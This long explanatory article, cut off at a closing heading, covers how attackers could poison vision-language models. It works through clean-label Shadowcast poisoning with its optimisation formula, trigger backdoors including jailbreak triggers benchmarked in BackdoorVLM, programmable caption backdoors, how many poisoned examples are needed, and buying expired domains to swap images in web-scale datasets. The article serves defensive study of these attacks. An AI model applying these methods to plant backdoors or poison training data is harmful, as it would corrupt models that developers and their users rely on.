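# How attackers could poison vision-language models through fine-tuning data, services and shared checkpoints

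## What is a vision-language model made from, and who supplies the parts?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds in text. For example, a user might give it a photograph of a street and ask how many cars are parked there. Businesses use VLMs to read scanned documents, operate software from screenshots and assess photographs of damage.

Most organisations that build a VLM start from a model that someone else trained, then add images from the web, answers that another model wrote, published datasets and rented computing power. Anyone who can alter one of these inputs before it reaches the developer can try *data poisoning*, which means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Tampering with the finished model files is a related attack. Researchers have carried out both in the laboratory, usually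 by giving themselves access to the data or the files at the outset. How an outsider would get that access depends on what the parts are and who handles them.

### Encoder, connector, language model

A typical VLM has three components. A *vision encoder* turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each patch of the image. A language model, like those behind text chatbots, produces the words. A small *connector* between them converts the features into the numerical form the language model uses for words.

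LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is the plainest example, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats it as a minimal template for the whole family. As Liu, Li and colleagues explained in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), they took the encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and the language model from Vicuna, an open chatbot. Their connector is a single matrix of numbers, W. If Z stands for the encoder's output for an image, the language model receives

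H = W · Z

and handles H like a run of extra words next to the user's question.

They trained the assembled model in two stages. In the first, on 595,000 images with captions, only W changed. The second stage was *visual instruction tuning*: fine-tuning on images paired with questions or instructions and model answers, 158,000 examples in this case. Here W and the language model both changed, while the encoder stayed frozen, meaning that training left its weights as they were. In each example the training adjusts the weights so as to raise the probability of the supplied answer, word by word, given the image and the question:

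p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(wordᵢ | image, question, earlier words of the answer)

This formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If an example pairs a picture of a cracked cup with the words "the cup is intact", training makes the model more likely to output those words.

Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write those 158,000 answers. It worked from captions and lists of objects with their positions, both taken from COCO, a public collection of photographs. The only human-written material at this step was a handful of sample dialogues. An error in a caption could pass into an answer because GPT-4 had no image to check it against.

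Larger developers follow the same plan with more data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team whose encoder began as an official checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) of Google's SigLIP-2. A two-layer connector joins the encoder to the team's own language model, Qwen3. The first stage trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens (fragments of text or image), and the later stages trained every component, including the encoder, on roughly two trillion more. For captions, the team collected images and accompanying text from the web and had an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, write fuller descriptions from both, a step known as *recaptioning*. For instruction tuning, the team selected and synthesised about 1.2 million examples from open datasets and web sources, a third of them text only, and used earlier Qwen models to discard poor questions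 and score answers. Even a company of Alibaba's size therefore relied on another firm's encoder, public datasets and strangers' web pages.

### Specialising a finished model

A business with a narrow task can skip all this by downloading a finished VLM and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples of its own. Such models are readily available. In December 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The licence permits modification and commercial use. Qwen hosts the model on Hugging Face, the best-known public *model hub* (a site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets). The model's page includes a ready-made request that a developer can paste into a coding agent. The agent then asks which dataset to use and runs the fine-tuning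 on Hugging Face's computers.

Most such projects train only an *adapter*, a small file of weight changes that the developer adds to the base model. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where the base model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted model computes

W′x = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

Here A and B are two thin matrices, r is their narrow dimension and α is a scaling factor. Only A and B change in training. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while A and B together hold 64,000 when r = 8. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) adapts a VLM to check scenes against safety rules by training 21.3 million of 7.1 billion parameters, or 0.30%.

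*PhoneQC* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project close to the business imagined in the following pages. People who sell a used phone online photograph it from six sides and upload a diagnostic screen, and staff fill in a form on its model, storage, battery, locks and defects before the phone arrives. The researchers froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL and trained a LoRA adapter to fill in the staff's part of the form. On 335 test orders, the score of the smaller of their two models rose from 26.6 to 33.3 out of 100, counting only the 93% of orders it answered. They conclude that human appraisal remains necessary, which seems right. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) uses a similar method on photographs of disaster damage, with both the encoder and the connector frozen.

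Fine-tuning datasets are small, and training on them takes little compute. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, Yasuno (2026) adapted a LLaVA model to Japanese bridge inspections on a consumer graphics card. Training on two thousand photographs with inspectors' notes took 2.9 hours, and adding more barely improved the results. A dataset this small is easier to poison, because forty bad examples make up 2% of it, but it is also easier to check, because one employee could look through all the photographs in a few days.

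A fault already present in a frozen encoder stays there, because the company's training never changes the encoder's weights. For the same reason, an attacker who downloads the same public encoder can work out in advance which features a given picture will produce during that training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), lists reused encoders, web data and lightweight adapters among the reasons why models of this kind face a heightened risk of poisoning.

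### A company that reads photographs of damaged goods

A hypothetical company settles damage claims for online shops. A customer photographs a cracked kettle or a torn sofa, and a VLM fills in a short form stating what the item is, what is wrong with it, how bad the damage is, and whether to pay the claim, refuse it or pass it to a member of staff. The company has several thousand old claims and a few software engineers, but no research group. Its old claims cover kettles well but musical instruments poorly, so it looks for more data.

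| What it takes | From whom | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | An open-model developer, through a model hub | The developer, anyone who takes over its account, or anyone who uploads an altered copy |
| Images | Web pages, and customers' own claims | Website owners and customers |
| Questions and answers | A published dataset | The publisher, and the authors of whatever the publisher copied |
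| Captioning model | Another open VLM or a paid service | Its supplier, and perhaps anyone whose picture can mislead it |
| Labelling | An outside firm | The firm's workers and subcontractors |
| Training platform | A cloud fine-tuning service | The operator, or an intruder in its systems |
| Ready-made adapter | A stranger's upload on a hub | The uploader |

The company has contracts with some of these suppliers and has never heard of others. Customers took the pictures in its own archive, so if the company retrains on past claims, every claimant can influence a small part of the training data, though staff write the decisions. Yasuno's bridge records are less exposed to outsiders because inspectors produced both the photographs and the notes.

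The company could also pay to fine-tune a closed model, as *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) did with OpenAI's GPT-4o on labelled pictures of damaged cars. One supplier would then provide both the base model and the platform, and the company would never hold the weights.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

An attacker could slip 40 photographs of one brand of suitcase into the company's training data, each showing a visibly cracked suitcase paired with the answer "no damage". The fine-tuned model may then overlook cracks in that brand. This is data poisoning with *dirty-label* examples, in which the text contradicts what a person sees in the image. A reviewer who compares the two will notice.

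A *clean-label* poison gets past a reviewer who makes that comparison, because the text correctly describes the picture. For example, an attacker could take a picture of a cracked suitcase with the text "cracked suitcase" and change the pixels slightly, so that the encoder's features for the picture resemble those of an intact suitcase. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to associate the word "cracked" with the features of intact suitcases.

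A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*. The company's model might grade claims sensibly but write "total loss, pay in full" whenever the photograph contains a round green sticker, which is the trigger. A trigger can also be an everyday object or a phrase in the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of triggers as a class of conditional patterns, since researchers have used long templates, topics and changes of language as well as single words.

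Reports of attacks often give two figures. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Forty poisoned examples are 1% of a set of 4,000, but only about 0.003% of Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million. The rate is easy to confuse with the number of poisoned examples, which is what mostly matters to an attacker who has to make each one by hand. The *attack success rate* is the share of target or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the company puts the green sticker on 100 lightly scratched items and the model declares 87 of them a total loss, the rate is 87%. That figure means little unless the same items are also tested without the sticker, because the model may declare ten of them a total loss anyway.

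Models often make mistakes that no attacker caused. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) examines how a strong open Qwen model fails on scratches, hairline cracks and shallow dents in insurance photographs. Li and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a language model's safety training. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and a planted fault can be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

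### Who would bother?

Fraud is a less compelling motive than it first seems, because a dishonest customer can already send in a picture of somebody else's broken kettle. Planting a backdoor is profitable only for someone who files many claims or sells the trick to others, and it is less profitable if staff check every large payment. A manufacturer has a steadier motive, since it gains on every claim, without needing a trigger, if the model rates its suitcases as sound and a rival's as fragile. For general-purpose models, the motive may be influence. Jain and colleagues describe an attack called Shadowcast, whose poison caused models to misidentify images and, more subtly, to write persuasive text. Other attackers may want to embarrass a developer or extort money from one. Someone who uploads a checkpoint with program code inside may be interested only in the computer that loads it.

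These people need different things from an attack. Li and colleagues list five aims found in the research: an effect when the trigger appears, normal performance otherwise, persistence through later training or repair, weaker safety behaviour, and transfer to other tasks, languages or models. A fraudster who poisons the claims company's own data doesn't need persistence, at least until the next retraining. Someone who tampers with a base checkpoint does, because every customer will train the model further.

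### Five tests for any route

The same questions apply to every route into the company's model, from a web page to a shared adapter.

1. **Can the attacker get in?** Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: adding training data, editing weights, releasing an adapter for others to download, and using a fine-tuning service from outside. Most published attacks assume access to the training data. That assumption fixes what the attacker holds and leaves open how the attacker came to hold it.

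2. **At what cost?** Money is part of it. So are skill, time and the chance of getting caught, which is higher for a contractor with a signed agreement than for an anonymous uploader.

3. **Does the attacker control the image, the text or both?** A website owner chooses both, until a developer recaptions the image and throws the text away. A claimant supplies the photograph and staff write the answer. A labelling worker has the reverse position, with control of the text and none over the picture. Dirty-label poison needs some hold on the text.

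4. **Does the poison survive processing?** Deng and colleagues shrank every picture to 448 pixels on its longer side. Yasuno dropped notes outside a set length and notes that failed to name both a part of the bridge and a type of damage, a filter that a false but well-formed note would pass. The Qwen team rewrote captions, removed near-duplicates and scored answers by model. Poison that gets through all this must still take hold in training, and results from one model may not carry over to another: when Li and colleagues retested attacks that edit a language model's weights, methods that had succeeded on earlier models lost their effect on modern open ones.

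5. **Has anyone seen it in use?** A laboratory result, a researcher's harmless trial on a live system and an attack with real victims are different grades of evidence. Silence counts for something, but for less than it would with ordinary break-ins, because a backdoor does nothing visible until somebody presents the trigger.

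## How much poison do laboratory attacks need, and what do they take for granted?

Researchers have measured how much poison an attack on a VLM needs and, in part, whether the poison survives processing. They have hardly studied how an attacker would get it into the training data, because they put it there themselves. Later studies followed the pattern of *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which made a VLM give false answers by using about fifty doctored pictures, each paired with a text that correctly described what a person would see.

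### Fifty pictures and a warning light

Suppose an attacker wants a model to tell drivers that a lit check-engine light means they are low on fuel. Xu and colleagues use clean-label poison. They pair pictures of fuel lights with correct texts and alter the pictures imperceptibly so that the encoder's features for them are close to those of an engine light. After training on such pairs, the model writes "low fuel" for ordinary photographs of engine lights.

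To find the altered picture, they solve

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

Here F is the vision encoder, x_o is a picture of the original concept (the engine light), x_d is an unaltered picture of the destination concept (the fuel light), and x_p is the poisoned picture. The first expression is the distance between two lists of features. The condition allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, which must be large enough for the features to move far enough but small enough that the picture still looks normal.

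The attack uses no trigger. Every driver who sends an ordinary photograph and asks an ordinary question gets the wrong answer, so the attack is no use to a fraudster who wants the model to give wrong answers only on demand.

The attacker must also choose the text carefully. A caption for a picture of a salad teaches the model nothing about health if it only lists the vegetables. Xu and colleagues therefore had a VLM write the captions and a language model rewrite them to stress the destination concept.

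The researchers tried four tasks. Two aimed to make the model misidentify what it saw, taking Donald Trump for Joe Biden or the engine light for the fuel light. The other two aimed to persuade users by having the model describe burgers and fries as nutritious food, or video games as good for children's physical health. The researchers mixed between 5 and 200 poisoned examples into a public set of 3,500 detailed image descriptions, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture with the encoder frozen and a LoRA adapter on the language model. For each task, they tested the fine-tuned model on 200 new pictures of the original concept.

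With thirty poisoned examples, under 1% of the set, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on the two identity tasks. With more than fifty, or 1.4%, it succeeded over 95% of the time for the politicians and over 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen nothing wrong.

In the persuasion tests, an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 already called video games healthy for about half the pictures, so only the increase above that rate can be attributed to the attack. Human raters found the poisoned model's answers coherent, but rated those about junk food slightly less relevant to the picture. This was presumably because of details like those in one answer, which defended a burger and fries by listing broccoli among the ingredients.

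Cropping and compressing pictures, which a developer might do anyway, did not reliably remove the attack's faint pixel changes. The attack still worked on all four tasks after random cropping and resizing. JPEG compression defeated it on one task, and an attacker who allowed for compression when making the pictures did better on most of the tasks. Recaptioning, by contrast, discards the text that the attacker wrote.

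The attack weakens more when the attacker's encoder differs from the target model's. Xu and colleagues made poison with two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used it on LLaVA-1.5. Success fell overall, although adding more poison generally raised it again. More poison did not reliably help in the junk-food task when the pictures were made with MiniGPT-v2. A private encoder therefore gives a developer some protection, which the claims company loses if it starts from a public checkpoint.

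Each picture took an average of 86 seconds to compute on a single workstation graphics card, so fifty take a little over an hour. It is unknown whether the method would work on something as fine as a hairline crack. Of the four tasks, the one with warning lights is closest to damage assessment, but the lights are bright, simple symbols that an encoder separates easily.

### Triggers in words and triggers in pictures

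Most later attacks plant backdoors. Their models, data and aims differ so much that their success rates were hard to compare until *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that tests twelve attacks under the same training setup. *BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. It froze the encoder and trained the rest of each model for two passes over the data.

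The benchmark groups backdoors by what the model does when triggered. The table gives attack success rates (%) on LLaVA-1.5 for a trigger word in the question and two kinds of image trigger. The last column shows the patch trigger again, but with 1,000 poisoned examples, about 5% of the training data.

| Threat type | Trigger word | Small patch | Faint picture over the whole image | Small patch, 5% poison |
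|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal: the model gives a fixed refusal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Malicious injection: it answers, then adds the attacker's sentence | 100.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| Jailbreak: it complies with a harmful request | 99.7 | 32.3 | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| Concept substitution: it calls a car a banana | 73.0 | 17.1 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Perceptual hijack: it describes the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture | 98.4 | 0.6 | 93.8 | 65.4 |

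A trigger word works almost every time, except for the car and the banana. A patch in the image rarely works with 200 examples but works well with 1,000. Even the 32.3% success rate for jailbreaking is not evidence of a working attack, because LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the same harmful requests before any fine-tuning. A trigger picture spread over the whole image does far better than the patch, probably because the model can detect it from any part. Its success depends on the model, however, and ranged from 30% to 72% on Qwen2.5-VL, where the trigger word remained almost as effective as before.

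Two of the twelve attacks have a longer history. One, ImgTrojan, dates from 2024 and uses an entire picture as the trigger, so the model misbehaves whenever someone submits that picture. It was designed for jailbreaking, and in *BackdoorVLM* it succeeded in 99.7% of jailbreak tests on LLaVA-1.5 and in all of them on Qwen2.5-VL. These rates are high, but the attack is of limited use against a business that assesses photographs, because a fraudster would have to send the claims company the trigger picture instead of a photograph of the suitcase.

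VL-Trojan combines an image patch, which the attacker computes using an encoder, with a short string of characters in the question. On LLaVA-1.5, the combination produced the planted refusal every time, as did the characters alone, but the patch alone never did. The other attacks with paired triggers showed the same imbalance on most tasks, where the text triggered the behaviour and the image had little effect.

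The characters alone could set off the attack partly because every poisoned example that contained them also contained the patch, so the model could fit the data by learning only the characters. After the team added examples that paired just one half of the trigger with an ordinary answer, the characters alone set off VL-Trojan's refusal in 9.3% of tests and the full combination did so in 98.8%. A simpler trigger that combined an ordinary word with a patch barely improved, working in 79.1% of tests with the word alone and 81.7% with both. Text still had more influence than images in these tests, but an attacker who puts more work into the data can make the model require both.

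How much this matters depends on who types the question. Users of a public chatbot write their own questions and can include a trigger word. The claims company writes the question itself and sends the same one with every photograph, so a claimant can't add a trigger word. A fraudulent claimant would have to use an image trigger, which needs more poison or a conspicuous change to the picture.

### One poisoning, any caption

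All of these backdoors fix the target before training, so an attacker who later wants the model to write something else has to poison it again. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) removed that restriction for image captions.

In one laboratory attack, researchers pasted a small, unrelated picture into the corner of an ordinary photograph and replaced the photograph's caption with a description of the small picture. A photograph of a climber on a cliff with a tiny camel in the corner would carry a caption about a camel. The small picture changes from one poisoned example to the next, so memorising any one pairing doesn't help the model much, and it instead learns a rule, roughly "if there is a picture in the corner, describe that". The attacker can then choose a new caption, find or generate a picture to match, and paste it into the corner of a photograph.

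A visible inset is a poor trigger because people notice it and because an unpoisoned model sometimes describes it anyway, as one did in 43% of Lin and colleagues' tests. They therefore used a method close to Shadowcast's to compute faint noise that makes a public encoder produce much the same features as the inset does. The noise had almost no effect on an unpoisoned model, which produced the target caption in under 2% of tests. On a poisoned LLaVA-1.6, with captions not used in the poisoning, the visible inset succeeded in 92% of tests, the noise in 86% and fainter noise in 69%. Two older attacks that work from a fixed list of targets succeeded in close to 100% of tests with targets on the list, but in none with a target outside it.

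Lin and colleagues defined success more loosely than the benchmark does. They used software to compare the model's caption with the target and counted anything above a similarity threshold, so a caption about a brown camel in profile can pass for one about a pale camel facing the viewer. That may be enough to spread a false impression, but an attack on a form where the answer is either "pay" or "refuse" has to produce the exact word, and they tested only captions.

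A programmable backdoor would be worth more to a criminal than a fixed one, because one successful poisoning could supply many buyers with different triggers. Each hidden trigger took between five and twenty-seven minutes to compute. The attack's weak point is its training data, because the inset is visible and the captions don't match the images (dirty-label poison), as when a photograph of a climber has a caption about a camel. Lin and colleagues leave to future work a version with accurate captions and a way to hide the inset during poisoning. They describe the number of poisoned pairs as small without giving a figure.

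### What the attacker already has

| Attack | Who places the samples | Control of image and text | Knowledge of the encoder | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, by Xu and colleagues | The researchers; they name crawling and crowdsourcing as possible routes | Both in training, and the text must match the picture; neither in use | The victim's own encoder, or a substitute with less success | 3,500 | About 50 |
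| Trigger word, in *BackdoorVLM* | The researchers | Question and answer in training; the question in use | None | 20,000 | 200 |
| ImgTrojan, as rerun in *BackdoorVLM* | The researchers | Image and answer in training; the image in use | None | 20,000 | 200 |
| VL-Trojan, as rerun in *BackdoorVLM* | The researchers | Image, question and answer in training; image and question in use | An encoder with which to design the patch | 20,000 | 200 |
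| Programmable backdoor, by Lin and colleagues | The researchers, in the role of a contributor of image-caption pairs | Both in training, with false captions; the image in use | None to poison; a public encoder to hide the trigger | 3,500 | No figure given |

The second column is the least informative, though an actual attacker would worry about it most. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker "can inject a certain amount of poison data". This is a reasonable way to isolate one question, but it means that a 95% success rate applies only if the attacker has managed to inject the poison, and none of these papers estimates how likely that is.

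The third column is more useful for distinguishing the attacks. All five require some influence over the text, and all but the trigger word also require some influence over the picture. A claimant, who controls only the photograph, therefore couldn't carry out any of them as designed. A website owner or dataset publisher could supply both text and picture. Shadowcast would be the natural choice for the publisher because its pairs look legitimate. A labelling worker, who controls only the text, couldn't plant an image trigger or a Shadowcast pair.

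Some studies assume a much more powerful attacker. To test a defence, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, poisoned 1,500 of 3,000 training examples, following the settings of earlier attack papers. They assume the attacker runs the whole fine-tuning job, as a dishonest service might, and has no reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. A high success rate under these conditions is weak evidence of what someone could achieve if they had to sneak each example into the training data.

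### Fifty examples or one and a half percent?

Shadowcast's fifty poisoned examples are about 1.4% of a fine-tuning set of 3,500. If the attack's effect depends on this share, an attacker would need 9,500 poisoned examples for the same effect with a set of 665,000 instructions, and about 17,000 with the 1.2 million examples that the Qwen team used.

Computing 9,500 pictures at Xu and colleagues' speed would take one graphics card nine and a half days, which is no great obstacle. Placing them would be much harder, because an attacker would have to get thousands of pictures of low-fuel lights into one dataset without anyone questioning why it contained so many dashboards. But if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pictures rather than their share of the dataset, fifty are still enough. They would make up 0.0075% of the larger set, and a reviewer who looked at a thousand random examples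 would probably see none of them.

It therefore matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. The best evidence comes from models that handle only text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish into each training set. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold drop in share.

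Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to the claims company's case. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared, with sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They found much the same when they trained an open Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, this function rises only from 1.9 at a thousand examples to 2.4 at a hundred thousand.

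Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different backdoor. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and supplied only "Sure" as the answer, so the training answers contained nothing harmful. With more than about fifty such examples, the models answered "Sure" almost every time the trigger appeared, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 10,000. Some open models then gave the harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop after "Sure".

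The trigger's absence from the clean data would explain these results well. Adding clean examples makes the poison rarer, but none of them trains the model to ignore the trigger. The model still takes its fifty steps towards the planted behaviour, and the steps in between mostly train it on other things.

However, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. In the German experiment, with 1,000 examples in all, it rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The order of the data also matters. When they placed all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run, a long stretch of clean data afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour weaken it much faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut the German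 backdoor's success rate to under 30%. But a defender usually can't write such examples without knowing what the attacker planted.

No one appears to have published the same test for VLM fine-tuning, and the existing VLM results don't separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples but kept the clean set at 3,500, so number and share rose together. They also rose together in *BackdoorVLM*, where the small patch failed with 200 poisoned examples and succeeded with 1,000, both times with 20,000 clean examples. *Phantasia* (2026), which presents a backdoor that adapts its answer to the picture, tests different amounts of poison, starting at 1,000 examples. Going up to 3,000 moved the success rate from 73.1% to 73.3% on questions about images and from 20.4% to 20.5% on captions, so more poison had evidently stopped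 helping by 1,000. The test doesn't show how many examples the attack needs to start working, or whether a larger clean set would raise that number.

The missing experiment is simple. Someone would mix the same fifty poisoned pairs into clean sets of 3,500, 35,000 and 350,000, keep the learning rate and the number of passes the same, and compare the results. This would take more computing time than most attack papers use, but any large laboratory could run it.

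For a VLM backdoor with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples will probably matter most again, since clean pictures don't contain the trigger either. The threshold may well be higher than fifty when the trigger is in the image. The patch needed somewhere between 200 and 1,000 examples, and more passes over the same data also raised its success, which suggests that the model needs repeated exposure to the patch, not just many different pictures containing it.

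Shadowcast is another matter, because it has no trigger. It attacks the model's belief about something ordinary, and a larger dataset may contain honest examples of that same thing. Take an idealised case. A model sees k poisoned examples and m honest ones whose features are practically identical, and it has to settle on a probability p of giving the false description. Training minimises

−k log p − m log(1 − p)

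and the minimum lies at p = k/(k + m). With fifty poisoned examples and ten honest ones, the model would give the false description 83% of the time. With five hundred honest ones it would do so 9% of the time. A backdoor corresponds to m = 0. Real fine-tuning makes only a pass or two over the data and starts from a model that already knows what an engine light is, so the figures indicate a direction and nothing more. But they do suggest that the size of the whole dataset is the wrong thing to compare the poison with. What counts against a false belief about engine lights is the number of honest engine lights.

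One result is compatible with this. *BackdoorVLM* tested Shadowcast on its car and banana, with 200 pictures to work from and 20,000 clean examples, and the attack scored 0.0% on both models. The paper attributes this to how different the two concepts are, since Xu and colleagues designed the attack for similar concepts, such as two politicians or two warning lights. That may be the whole explanation, but the clean examples came largely from everyday photographs, which presumably included many correctly described cars. Those examples may also have weakened the attack, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

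If honest examples do protect a model, they protect it better on subjects that appear often in its training data. The claims company's archive has a great many honest claims for kettles, which would help counteract false training examples about them. It has almost no honest claims for cracked violins, so little would counteract a few dozen poisoned pictures of them.

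## Can an outsider get chosen images into the training data through the web?

An attacker who has made fifty poisoned pictures still has to get them into somebody's dataset. Putting them on a new website is unlikely to work, because the attacker can't know which pages a developer will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, avoided this problem by starting with web addresses that datasets already list. They called the attack *split-view poisoning*, because the people who compile a dataset and the people who download it later see different pictures at the same address.

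### Buying an address that is already on the list

The biggest public image datasets are lists of web addresses for pictures, each with a caption, which is usually the alternative text that a web page supplies in case the picture doesn't load. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022, lists more than five billion pictures. The files would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of other people's pictures raises legal problems, so anyone training on LAION-5B has to download the pictures from the original websites.

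Split-view poisoning exploits the time between the listing and the download:

1. A maintainer crawls the web, filters the pictures for quality, and publishes their addresses and captions.
2. Some of the websites close. Their owners only rented the domain names, and once they stop paying, anyone can register the names again.
3. The attacker compares the list with the names on sale and buys one that hosted many of the listed pictures, or pictures whose captions mention a chosen subject.
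4. The attacker puts different pictures at the old addresses.
5. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new pictures with the old captions.

The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when. The maintainer's quality filters don't stop the attack because they ran on the old pictures, and any scores published with the list were computed from those pictures too. People who downloaded the dataset before the sale are safe.

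### What sixty dollars would have bought

Carlini and colleagues measured this for ten datasets. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Three more datasets in the table came out after the first version of their paper. The fifth column gives the minimum share of images that a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled.

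| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | For sale within $1,000 | Exact hash of each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already there |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already there |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
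| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-5B (three datasets) | 2022 | 5,861 | 0.29–0.55% | 0.01–0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No, only an approximate one |
| MMC4 | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| OBELICS | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |

Older lists have a larger share of their pictures on expired domains, but new lists have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought the domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. The buyer would have to keep renting the domains until the intended victim downloaded the pictures.

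To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and recorded the requests. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so no one received a false image. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from ordinary crawlers. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it contacted all six of that dataset's domains, requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on them, and made at least half of its requests for that dataset. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, since a developer using several internet addresses would not have been counted.

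This was strong evidence that an outsider can control images in the training data, which most work on poisoning assumes. But the evidence is from the web of 2022 and 2023, and an attacker who controls an image may still fail to change what a model learns.

### A thousand copies of one picture

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the swapped pictures would affect a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M so that nobody else's data changed. For each of ten everyday labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 pictures that were hosted on domains for sale and had the word in their captions. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture. After training on the altered dataset, the model assigned the target label to the chosen picture in six of the ten cases.

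A second test paired harmless pictures with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, to make an image generator's safety filter block those pictures. It worked for at least 90% of them. Each picture required replacing only 0.00025% of the dataset. This was probably enough because the picture appeared under hardly any other captions, so little in the remaining 400 million pairs contradicted the false ones.

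These results don't transfer easily to the claims company. Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model from scratch, whereas the company would use a ready-made one as its vision encoder and keep it frozen. The company could inherit the fault only if the encoder's developer had downloaded a poisoned list. The fault might well then affect the company's answers, because the language model gets all its information about an image from the encoder, but the experiment tested only the encoder.

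The attack also changed how the model interpreted one exact picture, which would suit someone who wants a particular photograph blocked or mislabelled. It wouldn't make a model overlook cracks in a brand of suitcase, because each new damage claim comes with a new photograph. A developer who removes duplicates after downloading, as the Qwen team did, would also discard nearly all of the thousand copies. An attacker could vary the copies to avoid this, but that would weaken the attack by an amount the test didn't measure.

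The most important limit is that a domain buyer can only choose existing captions, not write new ones. Backdoors that make a model refuse, or add the attacker's sentence to an answer, need that refusal or sentence in the training data, and a list of old captions is very unlikely to contain it. The buyer can still put a picture of an intact violin under the caption "cracked violin", or use a doctored picture of the kind Xu and colleagues used in Shadowcast. But Shadowcast relied on captions written to suit the attack, whereas alternative text from a closed shop is more likely to read "violin 3/4 brown". If the developer has a model write new captions after the download, even the old captions are lost.

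Controlling the text seems to help attackers a great deal. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned the training of CLIP models through the captions, and success levelled off at 35 poisoned examples per target picture. The datasets were much smaller than LAION-400M and the method was different, so 35 can only be roughly compared with 1,000.

### Has anyone done it?

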